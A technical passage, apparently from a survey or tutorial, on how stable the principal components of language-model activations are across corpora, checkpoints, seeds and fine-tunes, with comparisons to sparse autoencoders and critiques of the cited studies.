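|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4 | 2.44 | First axis |
| 24% | 4 | 3.92 | First axis |
| 26% | 4 | 4.08 | Second axis |
| 50% | 4 | 5.00 | Second axis |

If one analyst used 24% of the smaller corpus and another used 26%, they would report perpendicular first components. If each had a million independent activations and the scores were normally distributed within each corpus, their sampling errors would be only about 3 degrees, so both results would pass a split-half test.

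In this example, the first component of each corpus on its own is the first axis, but an equal mixture of the two has a different first component. Checking each corpus separately therefore can't replace checking the mixture, and a component of the mixture may reflect only the difference between the corpora.

The first component depends on each corpus's share of the tokens. If the smaller corpus supplies 10% of the documents but its documents are four times as long, it supplies 31% of the tokens, which is enough to switch the component. An analyst who has stored the token count, mean and covariance matrix of each corpus can compute the components for any proportion without running the model again. A plot of the first component against p then shows whether the chosen mixture is close to a point where the component switches.

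Changing the mix of corpora can change the principal components even if the corpora have equal means. If one corpus has the covariance matrix diag(4, 1) and the other diag(1, 4), the first component switches from the first axis to the second when the second corpus's share of the tokens passes one half.

To tell whether two corpora have different components or only appear to because of sampling error, the analyst can split each corpus into two halves by document and compare components both within each corpus and between corpora. If matched components have, for example, a cosine of 0.98 within each corpus and 0.60 between them, the corpora have different components. If the cosine is also 0.60 within each corpus, the low agreement between corpora is no evidence of a difference. All the halves should have a similar effective sample size, because smaller samples agree less even when they come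 from the same corpus.

### Evidence from attention keys and caches

The widest comparison across models and corpora is in *Loki* (Singhania, Singh and colleagues, 2024), which ran PCA on attention key vectors separately for every layer and head of 11 models, including Llama 2 and 3, Mistral, Mixtral, Pythia and Phi-3. The text came from three English corpora, WikiText-2, the web corpus C4 and BookCorpus. In several models with 128-dimensional keys, an average of about 80 components per head were needed to reach 90% of the variance. The number needed in a given layer was similar in all three corpora.

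These counts depend only on the eigenvalues, so equal counts don't show that the directions match. A count of 80 also limits how much the subspaces can differ, because any two 80-dimensional subspaces of a 128-dimensional space share at least 32 dimensions. Random ones have an expected overlap of 0.625.

Singhania and colleagues also tested whether components computed from one corpus work on other text. Their method selects the most relevant tokens using rough attention scores computed from the leading components of the keys, then computes exact scores for those tokens from all the dimensions. With a quarter of the dimensions and a quarter of the tokens, the model performed about equally well whether the components came from WikiText-103, C4 or BookCorpus. For Llama 2 7B, the tokens selected with rough scores and those selected with exact scores had a Jaccard similarity (shared tokens divided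 by all tokens in either selection) of about 0.9.

This is good evidence that the leading subspace of the keys transfers well enough to choose tokens. It is weak evidence about individual components, because rotating them within the retained subspace would leave every rough score unchanged. In one exception, perplexity rose from about 5 to over 10 when Singhania and colleagues ran PCA on the keys of Llama 3 8B after the rotary position encoding. Components computed before that encoding caused no such jump. Singhania and colleagues suggest that the components computed afterwards may reflect where tokens occurred in the calibration text.

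Staniszewski and Łańcucki tested calibration more thoroughly with a method that compresses the cache of keys and values a model stores while generating text. They removed the rotary encoding, left out the first four tokens of each text, joined the keys of all layers and heads into one vector per token, and did the same for the values. Then they ran centered PCA and gave the leading components more bits. In Mistral NeMo 12B, calibrating on 160,000 tokens instead of 20,000 lowered the reconstruction error of the keys from 0.184 to 0.156 at a nominal 32-fold compression, but raised the average score on five tests only from 71.6 to 72.6. At 256-fold compression, the average score rose from 42.3 to 51.0.

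They also drew five calibration sets from the same mixture of web text and mathematical reasoning. At 32-fold compression, accuracy on GSM8K (grade-school math) averaged 63.1%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points across the sets. At the same compression, calibrating on computer code changed some scores much more, as the table shows.

| Calibration text | GSM8K | MMLU (general knowledge) | Retrieval from long context |
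|---|---|---|---|
| Web and math, mean of five sets | 63.1 | 64.4 | 98.1 |
| Python | 59.0 | 64.3 | 99.7 |
| C | 50.2 | 64.7 | 96.2 |
| Assembly | 55.2 | 64.2 | 99.6 |

Without compression, the model scored 61.9, 64.5 and 99.5. Code calibration was therefore good enough for two of the tests but harmful for math. The loss of nearly 13 points with C is much larger than the variation between the five sets, although Staniszewski and Łańcucki tested only one calibration set for each programming language. The components may not be the only cause, because calibration also determines the mean and the number of bits for each component. Changing only the components would separate these effects.

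### Evidence from weighted subspaces and susceptibilities

Two further studies measure quantities other than the variance of activations. In Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *Beyond Variance*, the aim is to compress activations without losing factual knowledge. Instead of keeping the directions with the most variance, their method looks for a projection P that minimizes the average of

‖gᵀ(I − P)x‖²,

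where x is an activation and g is the gradient of the model's loss with respect to it. A direction with little variance can therefore be worth keeping if the loss is sensitive to it.

The resulting subspaces overlapped by more than 85% when the calibration text came from C4, WikiText-2 or Alpaca, a set of instructions and answers. When the text consisted of negated facts, the overlap fell below 60%. The main experiments kept about half of the dimensions. At that size, random subspaces overlap by 50%, so 60% would be close to chance and 85% would be less impressive than it sounds. Shihab and colleagues take the drop as a sign that their method finds directions specific to factual knowledge. But negating facts also changes the wording, so a control with true sentences containing similar negations would strengthen the argument.

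These figures can't be used as estimates for ordinary PCA. In layers where activations and gradients were strongly coupled, the median principal angle between the weighted subspaces and the ordinary ones was 45 degrees. In weakly coupled layers it was 12 degrees, so ordinary PCA might be about as stable as the weighted version there. However, Shihab and colleagues don't report the overlap between corpora for ordinary PCA.

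*Structural Inference* (Baker, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applied PCA to susceptibilities. A susceptibility estimates how the loss associated with one attention head would change if the data gave slightly more weight to a particular token in its context. The model was a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters and eight heads per layer. The data matrix had one row per token and one column per head, with 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets. After standardization, the first three components explained 95.34%, 1.83% and 0.73% of the variance in the first layer and 99.14%, 0.39% and 0.11% in the second.

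Components with such different eigenvalues should change little on a new sample of tokens. By the mixing formula, about 110 independent tokens would keep the typical mixing angle between the first layer's second and third components to 0.1 radian. PCA on eight columns is also much easier than PCA on thousands of activation coordinates, and even two random directions in eight dimensions have an average absolute cosine of 0.29. Baker and colleagues estimate the susceptibilities by randomly sampling weights near those of the trained model, so redrawing only the tokens would miss the error from sampling the weights.

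None of these studies compares single principal components of the residual stream between samples or corpora. *Two bugs in repeng* directly measures the split-half agreement of a single component, at 0.1 to 0.4, but the measurement used a small set of prompts and incorrectly constructed pairs. The results for keys and weighted subspaces make a stable subspace plausible, but they provide very little evidence about any one axis. Analysts who want to rely on a particular residual-stream component therefore have to measure its stability on their own data.

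### A repeat-run baseline across languages

A study of the Assistant Axis shows how much a repeat run adds to a comparison between datasets. This axis is a direction in the residual stream that separates a model's default behavior as an assistant from its behavior when playing another character. It is defined without using PCA, as the average activation in the default state minus the average over role-playing responses.

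*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) computed the axis separately for 31 languages in Qwen3-32B, using translations of the same 30 roles and 50 questions. At layer 32, the cosine between the English axis and those of the other languages ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. The axes from two independent English runs had a cosine of 0.969, and those from two Swahili runs had a cosine of 0.886.

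These repeat runs make it possible to estimate how much of the difference is noise. If the errors of two estimated axes are independent of each other and perpendicular to the true axes, then

observed cosine ≈ true cosine × √(r₁r₂),

where r₁ and r₂ are the cosines between repeat runs in each language. For English and Swahili, √(0.969 · 0.886) is about 0.93. Identical true axes would therefore have had an observed cosine of about 0.93, far above 0.378. Correcting for noise raises the estimate only to about 0.41, so the English and Swahili axes really do differ in this setup.

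The evidence for Spanish is much weaker because Yoo and colleagues report no repeat run for it. If its axis were as noisy as the Swahili one, noise alone could explain nearly all of the gap between 0.911 and 1. Translation errors could also cause differences, because a language model produced the translations and no human checked them. These errors would be the same in both runs of a language, so they wouldn't lower the repeat-run cosine.

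The cosines of 0.969 and 0.886 are also poor guides to the stability of principal components. The error in a mean difference depends on how much the responses vary and how many there are. The error in a component also depends on the eigengap, so the first component of the same responses could be much less reproducible. The design still applies to PCA, because every comparison between languages or corpora needs repeat runs within each one.

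### Reproducible oscillations that mean nothing

PCA can turn smooth data into regular waves that appear in every sample. The simplest case is a random walk, a path in which each point equals the previous one plus an independent random step. Consider a walk of T points in many dimensions, starting near the origin. The dot product of points s and t is approximately proportional to the smaller of s and t, because only the steps they share contribute on average. After centering, the T × T matrix of these products has eigenvectors close to

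cos(πkt/T), for k = 1, 2, 3, …

When PCA is applied to a long random walk in many dimensions, the scores on successive components follow cosine waves over the course of the walk. The first component's scores trace half a wave, the second's a full wave, and the third's one and a half. The kth eigenvalue is proportional to 1/k², so the first three components hold about 61%, 15% and 7% of the variance. *PCA of High Dimensional Random Walks with Comparison to Neural Network Training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) proves this result. A plot of the second score against the first is a parabola, which could easily be mistaken for a meaningful path.

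Another random walk would give the same score curves and the same parabola, but its components would point in unrelated directions, with cosines near zero between the two sets. Comparing only the plots would suggest perfect replication, which is a good reason to compare the vectors as well as the scores.

Comparing component vectors across samples fails as a check when the columns of the data matrix are token positions. For example, an analyst might record each text's score on some direction at 512 positions and run PCA on the table, with one row per text. Each component is a curve over positions. If neighboring positions have similar scores and the correlation between two positions depends only on their distance, the components are close to sine waves, starting with the slowest. Two halves of the texts have the same correlations, so they give nearly the same waves. *Phantom Oscillations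 in Principal Component Analysis* (Shinn, 2023) shows that either smoothness or shifts in time are enough to produce such waves and that ordinary cross-validation does not detect the problem.

Waves can also recur in ordinary PCA on activations. Suppose the average activation at each position follows a smooth curve through activation space, and the curve is the same in every text. PCA on these averages may give the same vectors and the same wave-like scores in every corpus. The components then describe a real property of the model, its smooth dependence on position, but they don't show that the model has a separate mechanism for each wave.

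To test for this, the analyst needs artificial data that is equally smooth but has no oscillation. For scores recorded along a text, a simple choice is

xₜ = r·xₜ₋₁ + noise,

where r is the measured correlation between neighboring positions, with the noise scaled to give the same variance as the real scores. The artificial table should have as many texts and positions as the real one and go through every step of the analysis, including any smoothing. Repeating this a few hundred times gives a range for the shape and variance share of each component. If the real components fall within that range, their waves are no evidence of an oscillation. If they fall outside it, the next step is to look for the same frequency in individual texts before PCA, where a real oscillation should appear as a peak in the power spectrum.

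To compare a path through activation space with a random walk, the analyst can take the differences between successive points, flip the sign of each at random, and add them back up in order. The new path has steps of the same sizes along the same lines, but no consistent direction. If PCA of the new path produces the same waves and similar variance shares, the original curve could have come from a random walk. Shuffling the points would be a poor comparison because it destroys the smoothness that produces the waves, so almost any smooth path would look significant.

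## Comparing components across checkpoints, fine-tunes and seeds

Two versions of a model can have different first principal components even when they read exactly the same text. The versions may be two checkpoints from one training run, a base model and its fine-tune, or two models trained from different random seeds. A low cosine between their first components has three common causes:

- the coordinates of the whole representation have rotated;
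- two eigenvalues have changed places;
- the model has gained or lost a dominant direction.

Rotating the activations leaves every distance between them unchanged, and two components can swap order after a tiny change in their variances. A new dominant direction is a much larger change in how the activations vary.

### Telling the causes apart

An analyst should first run both models, A and B, on the same tokens. Let X̃_A and X̃_B be their centered activations, with corresponding rows representing the same token. Four comparisons are then possible.

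One way to compare models A and B is to hold A's principal components fixed and measure how much B's activations vary along them. This makes sense only if both models use the same coordinates.

Correlating the scores doesn't require shared coordinates. If B's activations are a rotated copy of A's, B's components rotate in the same way, and each token keeps its scores apart from their signs. The correlation between the scores on A's component vᵢ (with eigenvalue λᵢ) and B's component wⱼ (with eigenvalue κⱼ) is

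rᵢⱼ = vᵢᵀCwⱼ / √(λᵢκⱼ), with C = X̃_AᵀX̃_B / n.

This also works when the models have different widths.

A fitted rotation, or orthogonal Procrustes fit, is the orthogonal matrix R that minimizes ‖X̃_B R − X̃_A‖_F. If the SVD of X̃_BᵀX̃_A is PSQᵀ, then R = PQᵀ. A rotation cannot explain any difference that remains after the analyst applies R to B's activations. R has d(d − 1)/2 free parameters, about 8.4 million for d = 4,096, so it can fit noise. The analyst should therefore fit it on some documents and test it on others.

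Finally, principal angles between the top-k subspaces show whether the leading directions span the same subspace, regardless of their order. The table shows the results to expect from each cause on its own.

| Cause | Variance of B along A's components | Top-k subspaces | Scores on the same tokens | Effect of a fitted rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large rotation of all coordinates | Near the average for any direction | Large angles | Match at the same ranks | Restores agreement |
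| Two eigenvalues change places | Similar values in a different order | Small angles if both components are in the top k | Match at swapped ranks | Little change |
| A dominant direction appears | Similar values, but a smaller share of the total | One large angle | One component of B has no match | One component still has no match |

All three can happen at once. Score correlations are the best starting point because they are valid whether or not the coordinates have rotated. Each model also needs its own split-half comparison, since sampling error alone can lower any of these measures.

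### When eigenvalues cross

Suppose the covariance matrix of two coordinates changes during training as

[1 + t, ε; ε, 1 − t],

where ε is a small positive constant and t rises slowly from −10ε to 10ε. The eigenvalues are 1 ± √(t² + ε²), and the first component makes an angle φ with the first axis, where

tan 2φ = ε/t.

The table uses ε = 0.001.

| t | First eigenvalue | Second eigenvalue | Angle of the first component |
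|---|---|---|---|
| −0.010 | 1.0100 | 0.9900 | 87.1° |
| −0.001 | 1.0014 | 0.9986 | 67.5° |
| 0 | 1.0010 | 0.9990 | 45.0° |
| 0.001 | 1.0014 | 0.9986 | 22.5° |
| 0.010 | 1.0100 | 0.9900 | 2.9° |

The first component turns by 84 degrees, while neither eigenvalue changes by as much as 1%. The eigenvalues are identical at the start and end, so eigenvalue plots for those two points would look the same. More than half of the turn happens between t = −ε and t = ε. If ε were zero, the two directions would stay fixed and the first component would jump from the second axis to the first at t = 0.

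"PC1" can name different directions at two checkpoints. If one axis tracked topic and another tracked punctuation, a chart of PC1 over training would switch from punctuation to topic when the two swapped rank, even though each variance had changed by only 2%.

Matching components by cosine doesn't fully solve this, because the result depends on how far apart the checkpoints are. Between the first and last rows of the table, the old first component has a cosine of 0.10 with the new first component and 0.995 with the new second, so matching shows a swap. With many closely spaced checkpoints, each first component is most similar to the next first component, so matching step by step follows a single "first component" through the whole rotation and never shows a swap. An analyst who matches neighboring checkpoints should also compare every checkpoint with one fixed reference.

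Sampling error makes the crossing even harder to follow. With a million independent activations, the mixing formula gives a typical error of about 3 degrees at either end and about 29 degrees at t = 0, which is too large for the estimated direction to mean much.

It is usually clearer to choose directions at one checkpoint and plot the variance along each at all the others. In this example, the variance along the first axis rises steadily from 0.99 to 1.01, and the variance along the second falls from 1.01 to 0.99. This method requires coordinates that stay fixed during training.

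### Rotation between checkpoints

In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) tested whether coordinates stay fixed between steps 3,000 and 143,000 at layer 3 of Pythia-70M, by transferring a sparse autoencoder (SAE) rather than principal components between the two checkpoints. The SAE's explained variance was 0.907 at the checkpoint it was trained on and −0.86 at the other, where its squared error was 1.86 times that of predicting the mean. After a fitted rotation, the explained variance rose from −0.86 to 0.73.

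The rotation recovered about 90% of the loss, which is good evidence that the coordinates at step 3,000 are not interchangeable with those at step 143,000, so a cosine between raw components from these two checkpoints would be hard to interpret. However, an SAE can also fail because the mean or scale of the activations has changed, and McCann reports no control that corrects only those. The result covers one pair of checkpoints at one layer of one small model, and McCann calls it a single data point.

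The size of the rotation is harder to interpret. McCann measured the distance of the rotation R from the identity matrix I as ‖R − I‖_F and got 16.81. A random rotation in 512 dimensions gives about 32.0. McCann concludes that drift between checkpoints covers about half the volume of rotation space that differences between seeds do.

Half the distance is not half the volume. For any orthogonal matrix,

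‖R − I‖²_F = 2d − 2 tr R,

where the trace, tr R, is the sum of the diagonal entries. Each diagonal entry is the cosine between a coordinate axis and its rotated image. A distance of 16.81 gives an average cosine of 1 − 16.81²/1,024, or about 0.72. For random rotations, the trace averages zero with a standard deviation of about 1, so nearly all distances fall between 31.9 and 32.1. A distance of 16.81 requires a trace of about 371. The share of all rotations that are this close to the identity is practically zero. So the two checkpoints have far more of their coordinate system in common than "half" suggests.

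We also can't tell from the distance whether a particular component moved. An average cosine of 0.72 could mean that every axis turned by about 44 degrees. It could also mean that 141 of the 512 axes turned by 90 degrees and the other 371, possibly including every leading component, stayed where they were.

Directions with little variance make this worse. They barely affect the quality of the fit, so the fitted rotation is almost arbitrary there, yet they count as much toward the distance as the leading directions. McCann's other model is a two-layer transformer that tracks nested brackets. Between steps 30,000 and 58,000, the fitted rotation at its input embedding had a distance of 10.4, close to the 11.3 expected for a random rotation in 64 dimensions. But the SAE still explained at least 90% of the variance there without any rotation. The task uses nine tokens and a six-dimensional code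 for position, so the input activations can span at most 15 dimensions. If the fit had filled the other 49 at random, they alone would have produced a distance of about 9.9.

For PCA, vᵀRv is a more useful measure than ‖R − I‖_F. It is the cosine between a component v and its rotated image Rv, and it can be close to 1 for the leading components even when ‖R − I‖_F is large.

A fitted rotation can also remove a change that matters. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) studied the unembedding matrix, which produces the next-token scores. It used final activations from step 1,000 of Pythia-1B to test whether the model preferred the right verb form after phrases like "The keys to the cabinet". Accuracy was 80.0% with the unembedding matrix from the same step and 92.5% with the one from the end of training. Rotating the later matrix to fit the earlier one as closely as possible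 reduced accuracy to 56.6%. The rotation evidently moved the directions that separated the two verb forms. Analysts should therefore report results both before and after fitting a rotation.

### How the spectrum changes during pretraining

Pretraining also changes the eigenvalues. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, tracked them through the training of Pythia and OLMo-2 models. At each checkpoint, they took the last-layer activation at the last token of each text and computed the effective rank and the exponent α of a power law fitted to the eigenvalues.

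The activations went through three phases during training. While the learning rate was still rising, they collapsed onto a few directions. Their effective rank then grew by a factor of two to three, and α fell. Later, the variance became concentrated in the leading directions again. The training loss fell almost steadily throughout all three phases. Intermediate layers followed the same pattern, and OLMo-2 7B showed signs of further expansion and contraction late in training.

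These phases affect how accurately an analyst can estimate the components. Halving α quadruples the number of activations needed for a given accuracy. If the analyst uses the same number of tokens at every checkpoint, components will seem to drift faster during the expansion simply because their sampling errors are larger. A split-half test at a single checkpoint wouldn't reveal this, so the analyst has to repeat the test at each one.

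The effective rank and α can't show whether any direction has turned. A change in the leading components also doesn't necessarily affect what a model can do. When Li and colleagues removed the top ten directions from Pythia-1B's representation, its accuracy on SciQ, a set of multiple-choice science questions, went from 83.8% to 84.9%. When they kept only those ten directions, accuracy fell to 22.5%. OLMo-2-7B scored 97.0% with all its directions, 96.6% without the top ten and 15.5% with only the top ten. A study of how such a model learns to answer these questions could therefore miss most of what the model uses if it tracked only the first ten components.

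Massive activations are a clear case of a model gaining a dominant direction. In Pythia, they emerge around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training. If an analyst keeps the first token of each text, the first component may describe ordinary variation before that step, but afterwards it points toward the massive activation. The old first component then moves to second place or mixes with others. Excluding the same list of tokens at every checkpoint avoids this.

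The direction of the massive activation also takes time to settle. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) ranked coordinates by their size on the attention-sink token. In Pythia-410M, the three largest coordinates at the end of training had held the top three ranks since about step 4,000. In a model with 51 million parameters, the index of the largest coordinate changed from 221 to 308 and then to 207, settling by about step 5,000. A first component that mostly followed the largest coordinate would have turned twice, by up to 90 degrees each time.

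The top three coordinates stayed the same across ten unrelated passages, so this component could pass every test on new text at one checkpoint and still be nearly perpendicular to its counterpart a few thousand steps later. Even after the coordinates settle, their relative sizes keep changing. In Pythia-410M, the gap between the few largest coordinates and the rest kept widening until the last checkpoint, as medium-sized ones shrank.

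The unembedding matrix changes most even earlier. He et al. centered its rows at each of 32 checkpoints, found the ten leading directions, and measured how far that subspace had turned since the previous checkpoint. The largest movement was between steps 128 and 256 in Pythia-160M and Pythia-1B, and between steps 256 and 512 in Pythia-6.9B. For the top 50 directions, the largest movement came one interval later. These results give movement per interval rather than per step, and the intervals grow longer during training, which makes the early peak more striking.

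This evidence is about weights, whose leading directions may differ from those of the activations. The matrix's leading directions are also partly arbitrary. As with the gains inside the network, changing a gain in the final normalization and compensating in the matrix can rotate these directions without changing any output.

Centering matters here too. In Pythia-1B, Pythia-6.9B and OLMo-2-7B, the raw matrix's average row and first singular vector had an absolute cosine close to 1 late in training. Without centering, a stable first direction would show only that the direction of the average row had stopped changing.

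He and colleagues also found an anomaly in Pythia-1B's matrix at step 116,000, long after the early reorganization. Anyone who compared only that checkpoint with the final one could mistake an isolated irregularity for a trend. Including a checkpoint on each side is an easy way to catch this.

McCann's comparison starts at step 3,000. By then the unembedding matrix has gone through its largest changes and massive activations have appeared, but McCann still finds a large change in coordinates. An analyst therefore can't assume that components are fixed once these early changes are over.

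### Components from different seeds

Models trained from different seeds have no common starting point, so nothing forces them to use the same coordinates. McCann compared nine seeds of Pythia-70M and found that an SAE trained on one seed usually failed on the others, with average explained variance between −2.11 and 0.75 depending on the layer. After a fitted rotation R, the range was 0.85 to 0.99. R's average distance from the identity, ‖R − I‖_F, was 31.99, almost exactly the 32.0 expected for a random rotation.

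McCann also found that the eigenvalues of R matched those of random rotations and concluded that a uniformly random rotation relates the coordinates of different seeds. The eigenvalues and R's distance from the identity don't establish this, because a matrix that only relabels the coordinates can pass both tests. For example, a matrix that shifts each of the 512 coordinates one place along, with the last moving to the front, is at a distance of exactly 32 from the identity, and its eigenvalues are spread evenly around the unit circle.

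McCann checked for relabeling. The nearest permutation was at a distance of 29.6 from R, about as close as expected for a random rotation. This rules out a complete relabeling, but some coordinates could still correspond weakly.

Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with a random rotation. When McCann trained separate SAEs on each seed, the directions in their dictionaries matched across seeds with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93. If the coordinates were randomly rotated, the best match among 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions would have a cosine of about 0.16. The high cosines may come from something other than the language models, such as identical starting values for the SAEs, but McCann doesn't test this.

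A more direct test found a small but consistent advantage for the original coordinates over randomly rotated ones. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models on 627 sentences and averaged the activations over each sentence, leaving out the first token. They matched each coordinate of one model to the most strongly correlated coordinate of another, then measured the correlation on new sentences. If the coordinates were arbitrary, randomly rotating one model's activations before matching would make no difference.

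When Pythia-160M was compared with 12 other models, the average correlation was 0.27 in the original coordinates and 0.25 after a random rotation. The rotation lowered the correlation in all 12 comparisons. A second Pythia-160M trained from a different seed had a higher correlation, 0.30, but random rotation lowered it by a similar amount. The best rotation de Varda and colleagues found gave much better matches than the original coordinates.

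The preference for the original coordinates is mostly learned. In pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their seed, the original coordinates' average advantage in correlation rose from 0.003 before training to 0.014 at step 143,000, growing most after about step 30,000. Different seeds therefore become slightly more alike in their individual coordinates during training, but this advantage is far too small to make raw component vectors comparable.

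A raw comparison can be misleading, as the coordinates that carry massive activations show. McClendon and colleagues list the top three of these coordinates for three seeds of Pythia-410M.

| Seed | Largest coordinates |
|---|---|
| Default | 357, 130, 966 |
| Seed 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Seed 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

Because no coordinate appears twice, the three models' first components could be nearly perpendicular if a massive activation controls each one, even though they all do the same thing, separating one token from the rest. Their scores on the same text would be almost perfectly correlated if the massive activation is on the same token in each model, but that isn't guaranteed because its position also varied between seeds.

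For ordinary components, an analyst should match scores or apply a fitted rotation before comparing vectors, and should never average raw components over seeds. The high explained variance after rotation suggests that seeds have similar leading subspaces, since the leading directions account for most of the variance. It is much weaker evidence that individual directions are similar. Even after rotation, an SAE feature's activity on one Pythia-70M seed had an average correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44 with its activity on another. None of these experiments matched single principal components across seeds, so it is unknown whether the third component of one seed has a counterpart in another.

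### Base and instruct models

Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights, so there is much less reason to expect a large rotation. McCann cites a finding by Kissane and colleagues that SAEs transfer between base and chat models with only light fine-tuning. Raw cosines are therefore a reasonable first comparison, though a fitted rotation is still a useful check.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports nearly identical persona components in the base and instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B. These components describe how activations vary as a model plays different characters. Their similarity suggests that they already exist before instruction tuning.

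But both models processed text written by the instruct model. This isolates the effect of the weights, because any difference between the components must come from the models. Similarity is harder to interpret, because the text already contains the instruct model's way of playing each character, and two closely related networks processing it will have much of their variation in common. If the base model wrote its own text, it might play the same characters quite differently, and its components could then differ too.

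Running the base and instruct models on text generated by each, four runs in total, would separate the effects of the text and the weights. If the components depend only on the text, both models will have the same components on a given text, but they will differ between texts. If the components depend only on the weights, each model will have its own, the same on both texts. Near-identical components in all four runs would be strong evidence that the persona directions existed before instruction tuning.

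Comparing components of ordinary text, such as news articles, would also help. If these are just as similar between the two models, the agreement reflects how little fine-tuning changed the network overall and isn't specific to personas.

The spectrum can also change while the components stay nearly identical. Li and colleagues report that supervised fine-tuning and direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, spread the variance over more directions, and that reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers concentrated it again. Fine-tuning could double the variance along one component and halve it along another without changing either one's direction. It could also make two eigenvalues cross, which swaps the order of their components, so researchers should match components by direction before concluding that fine-tuning replaced one.

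### What a PCA shift measures

Some studies measure the effect of training by how far a model's average principal component scores move. In *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play*, Li, Tadiparthi and colleagues (2026) train reasoning models to recover from errors inserted into their reasoning, partly by having each model imitate short corrections that it wrote itself. They argue that this disturbs the model's representations less than imitating a stronger model's corrections, as measured by a metric called PCA shift.

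Such a metric measures different things depending on where its axes come from. Let μ_A and μ_B be the average activations before and after training, and let the columns of V_A and V_B be each model's leading principal components.

| How the analyst chooses the axes | Difference in average scores |
|---|---|
| Fitted before training and used for both models | V_Aᵀ(μ_B − μ_A) |
| Fitted once on the pooled activations (V) | Vᵀ(μ_B − μ_A) |
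| Refitted for each model, subtracting its own mean | 0 |
| Refitted for each model, without subtracting a mean from the scores | V_Bᵀμ_B − V_Aᵀμ_A |

The difference in mean component scores between two checkpoints measures how far the average activation has moved, provided both are scored on the components fitted before training. If the components are refitted and each checkpoint is centered on its own mean, the difference is always zero because both mean scores are zero.

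The metric in the last row mixes movement of the activations with movement of the axes. Suppose the average activation is (3, 0) before and after training, but the first component turns from (1, 0) to (0, 1). The average score falls from 3 to 0. If the component only flipped sign, the score would change from 3 to −3. If the average activation instead moves from (3, 0) to (0, 3) and the component turns with it, the score stays at 3 even though the average has moved by 4.2.

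If the axes are refitted for each model, a smaller PCA shift is not evidence that training disturbed the representations less. The comparison between self-written and external corrections is meaningful as long as the axes are fitted once and both trained models use them. A separate pooled fit for each trained model would not meet this condition, because each pooled covariance matrix includes the difference between the two means in that pool, which can tilt the axes toward that difference.

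Even fixed axes capture only part of the movement. If the average activation moves far in a direction orthogonal to the top two components, a two-dimensional plot won't show it. Reporting the full distance ‖μ_B − μ_A‖ alongside the shift along the fixed axes avoids this problem and doesn't require PCA.

Scores also change when all activations grow or shrink. When McClendon and colleagues continued a training run with weight decay, which steadily pulls weights toward zero, the median size of the activations fell by 11% with a constant learning rate and by 18% with a falling one. If every activation shrank by 11%, an average score of 30 would drop to 26.7 with no change in direction.

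The comparison also depends on the text the models process. A model trained to check its reasoning may write longer and more cautious answers, and that alone would change its average activation on its own answers. Both models should process the same answers if the aim is to measure a change in the network.

Movements in opposite directions can also cancel in an average. If training moves the activations of half the prompts by +5 along a component and those of the other half by −5, the average shift is zero. Averaging the distance each token's activation moved would give 5.

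## Comparing the stability of PCA and sparse autoencoders

PCA is deterministic, while a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns different features from different random seeds. This is a common argument for PCA, but it compares two different experiments. Running an exact PCA solver twice on the same matrix repeats the same calculation, so it tests neither sampling error nor preprocessing. Retraining an SAE with a new seed changes the starting point of the optimization. If the seed, data and data order were the same and the software were deterministic, the retrained SAE would also be identical.

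### Why the seed matters

An SAE's encoder turns an activation x into a code z, a long list of coefficients that are mostly zero. Its decoder rebuilds the activation as Dz + b, where b is a fixed vector. Each column of the dictionary D is the direction of one feature. A ReLU SAE keeps its codes sparse with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the coefficients. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero.

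Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, attribute the dependence on the seed to the loss function, which has many local optima where training can end up. PCA doesn't have this problem. If the largest eigenvalue is distinct, the variance vᵀΣv along a unit vector v has no local maxima except at the first component and its negative.

SAEs trained from the same random seed can look more alike. Paulo and Belrose learned from DeepMind's interpretability team that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a public collection for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed. They think another group's success in matching features between layers probably depended on the shared seed.

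### Different dictionaries, different codes

PCA is ambiguous only in its signs and within near-degenerate subspaces, but an SAE can be ambiguous in more ways. The order of its features is arbitrary, though matching features between SAEs resolves this. Two different dictionaries can also reconstruct the activations about equally well, and even two SAEs with the same dictionary can use different features for the same activation.

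Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. They construct a dictionary for which every encoder has a rival that is just as sparse and just as accurate but uses different features on some inputs. A two-dimensional version needs only four features:

(1, 0), (0, 1), (2, 1)/√5 and (1, 2)/√5.

The activation (3, 3) is 3 times the first feature plus 3 times the second. It is also √5 times the third plus √5 times the fourth. Both codes are exact and use two features, but they share no features. A TopK limit of two favors neither code. An L1 penalty would favor the second, whose coefficients add up to about 4.5 instead of 6.

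This impossibility theorem shows that such dictionaries exist, but it doesn't show that training produces them. In the proof, all the features lie in a subspace with k dimensions, where k is the number of features a code may use. With k = 40 and 768-dimensional activations, such a dictionary would probably reconstruct most activations badly. A real dictionary could still contain small groups of features with the same problem.

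Nelson and colleagues also prove a positive result. It requires that the codes be varied enough and that the features used by any two typical inputs be nearly perpendicular when taken together. Formally, every code z that uses only those features must satisfy

(1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖²

for some small δ. The four features above fail this condition, because the code (3, 3, −√5, −√5) decodes to zero. When the condition holds, the dictionaries and codes of separate runs converge, apart from order and sign, as the reconstruction error goes to zero. (Nelson and colleagues later found one of their original assumptions too weak while checking the proof by computer, and replaced it.) SAEs trained on real activations have a substantial reconstruction error, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that they are stable.

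### Features shared between seeds

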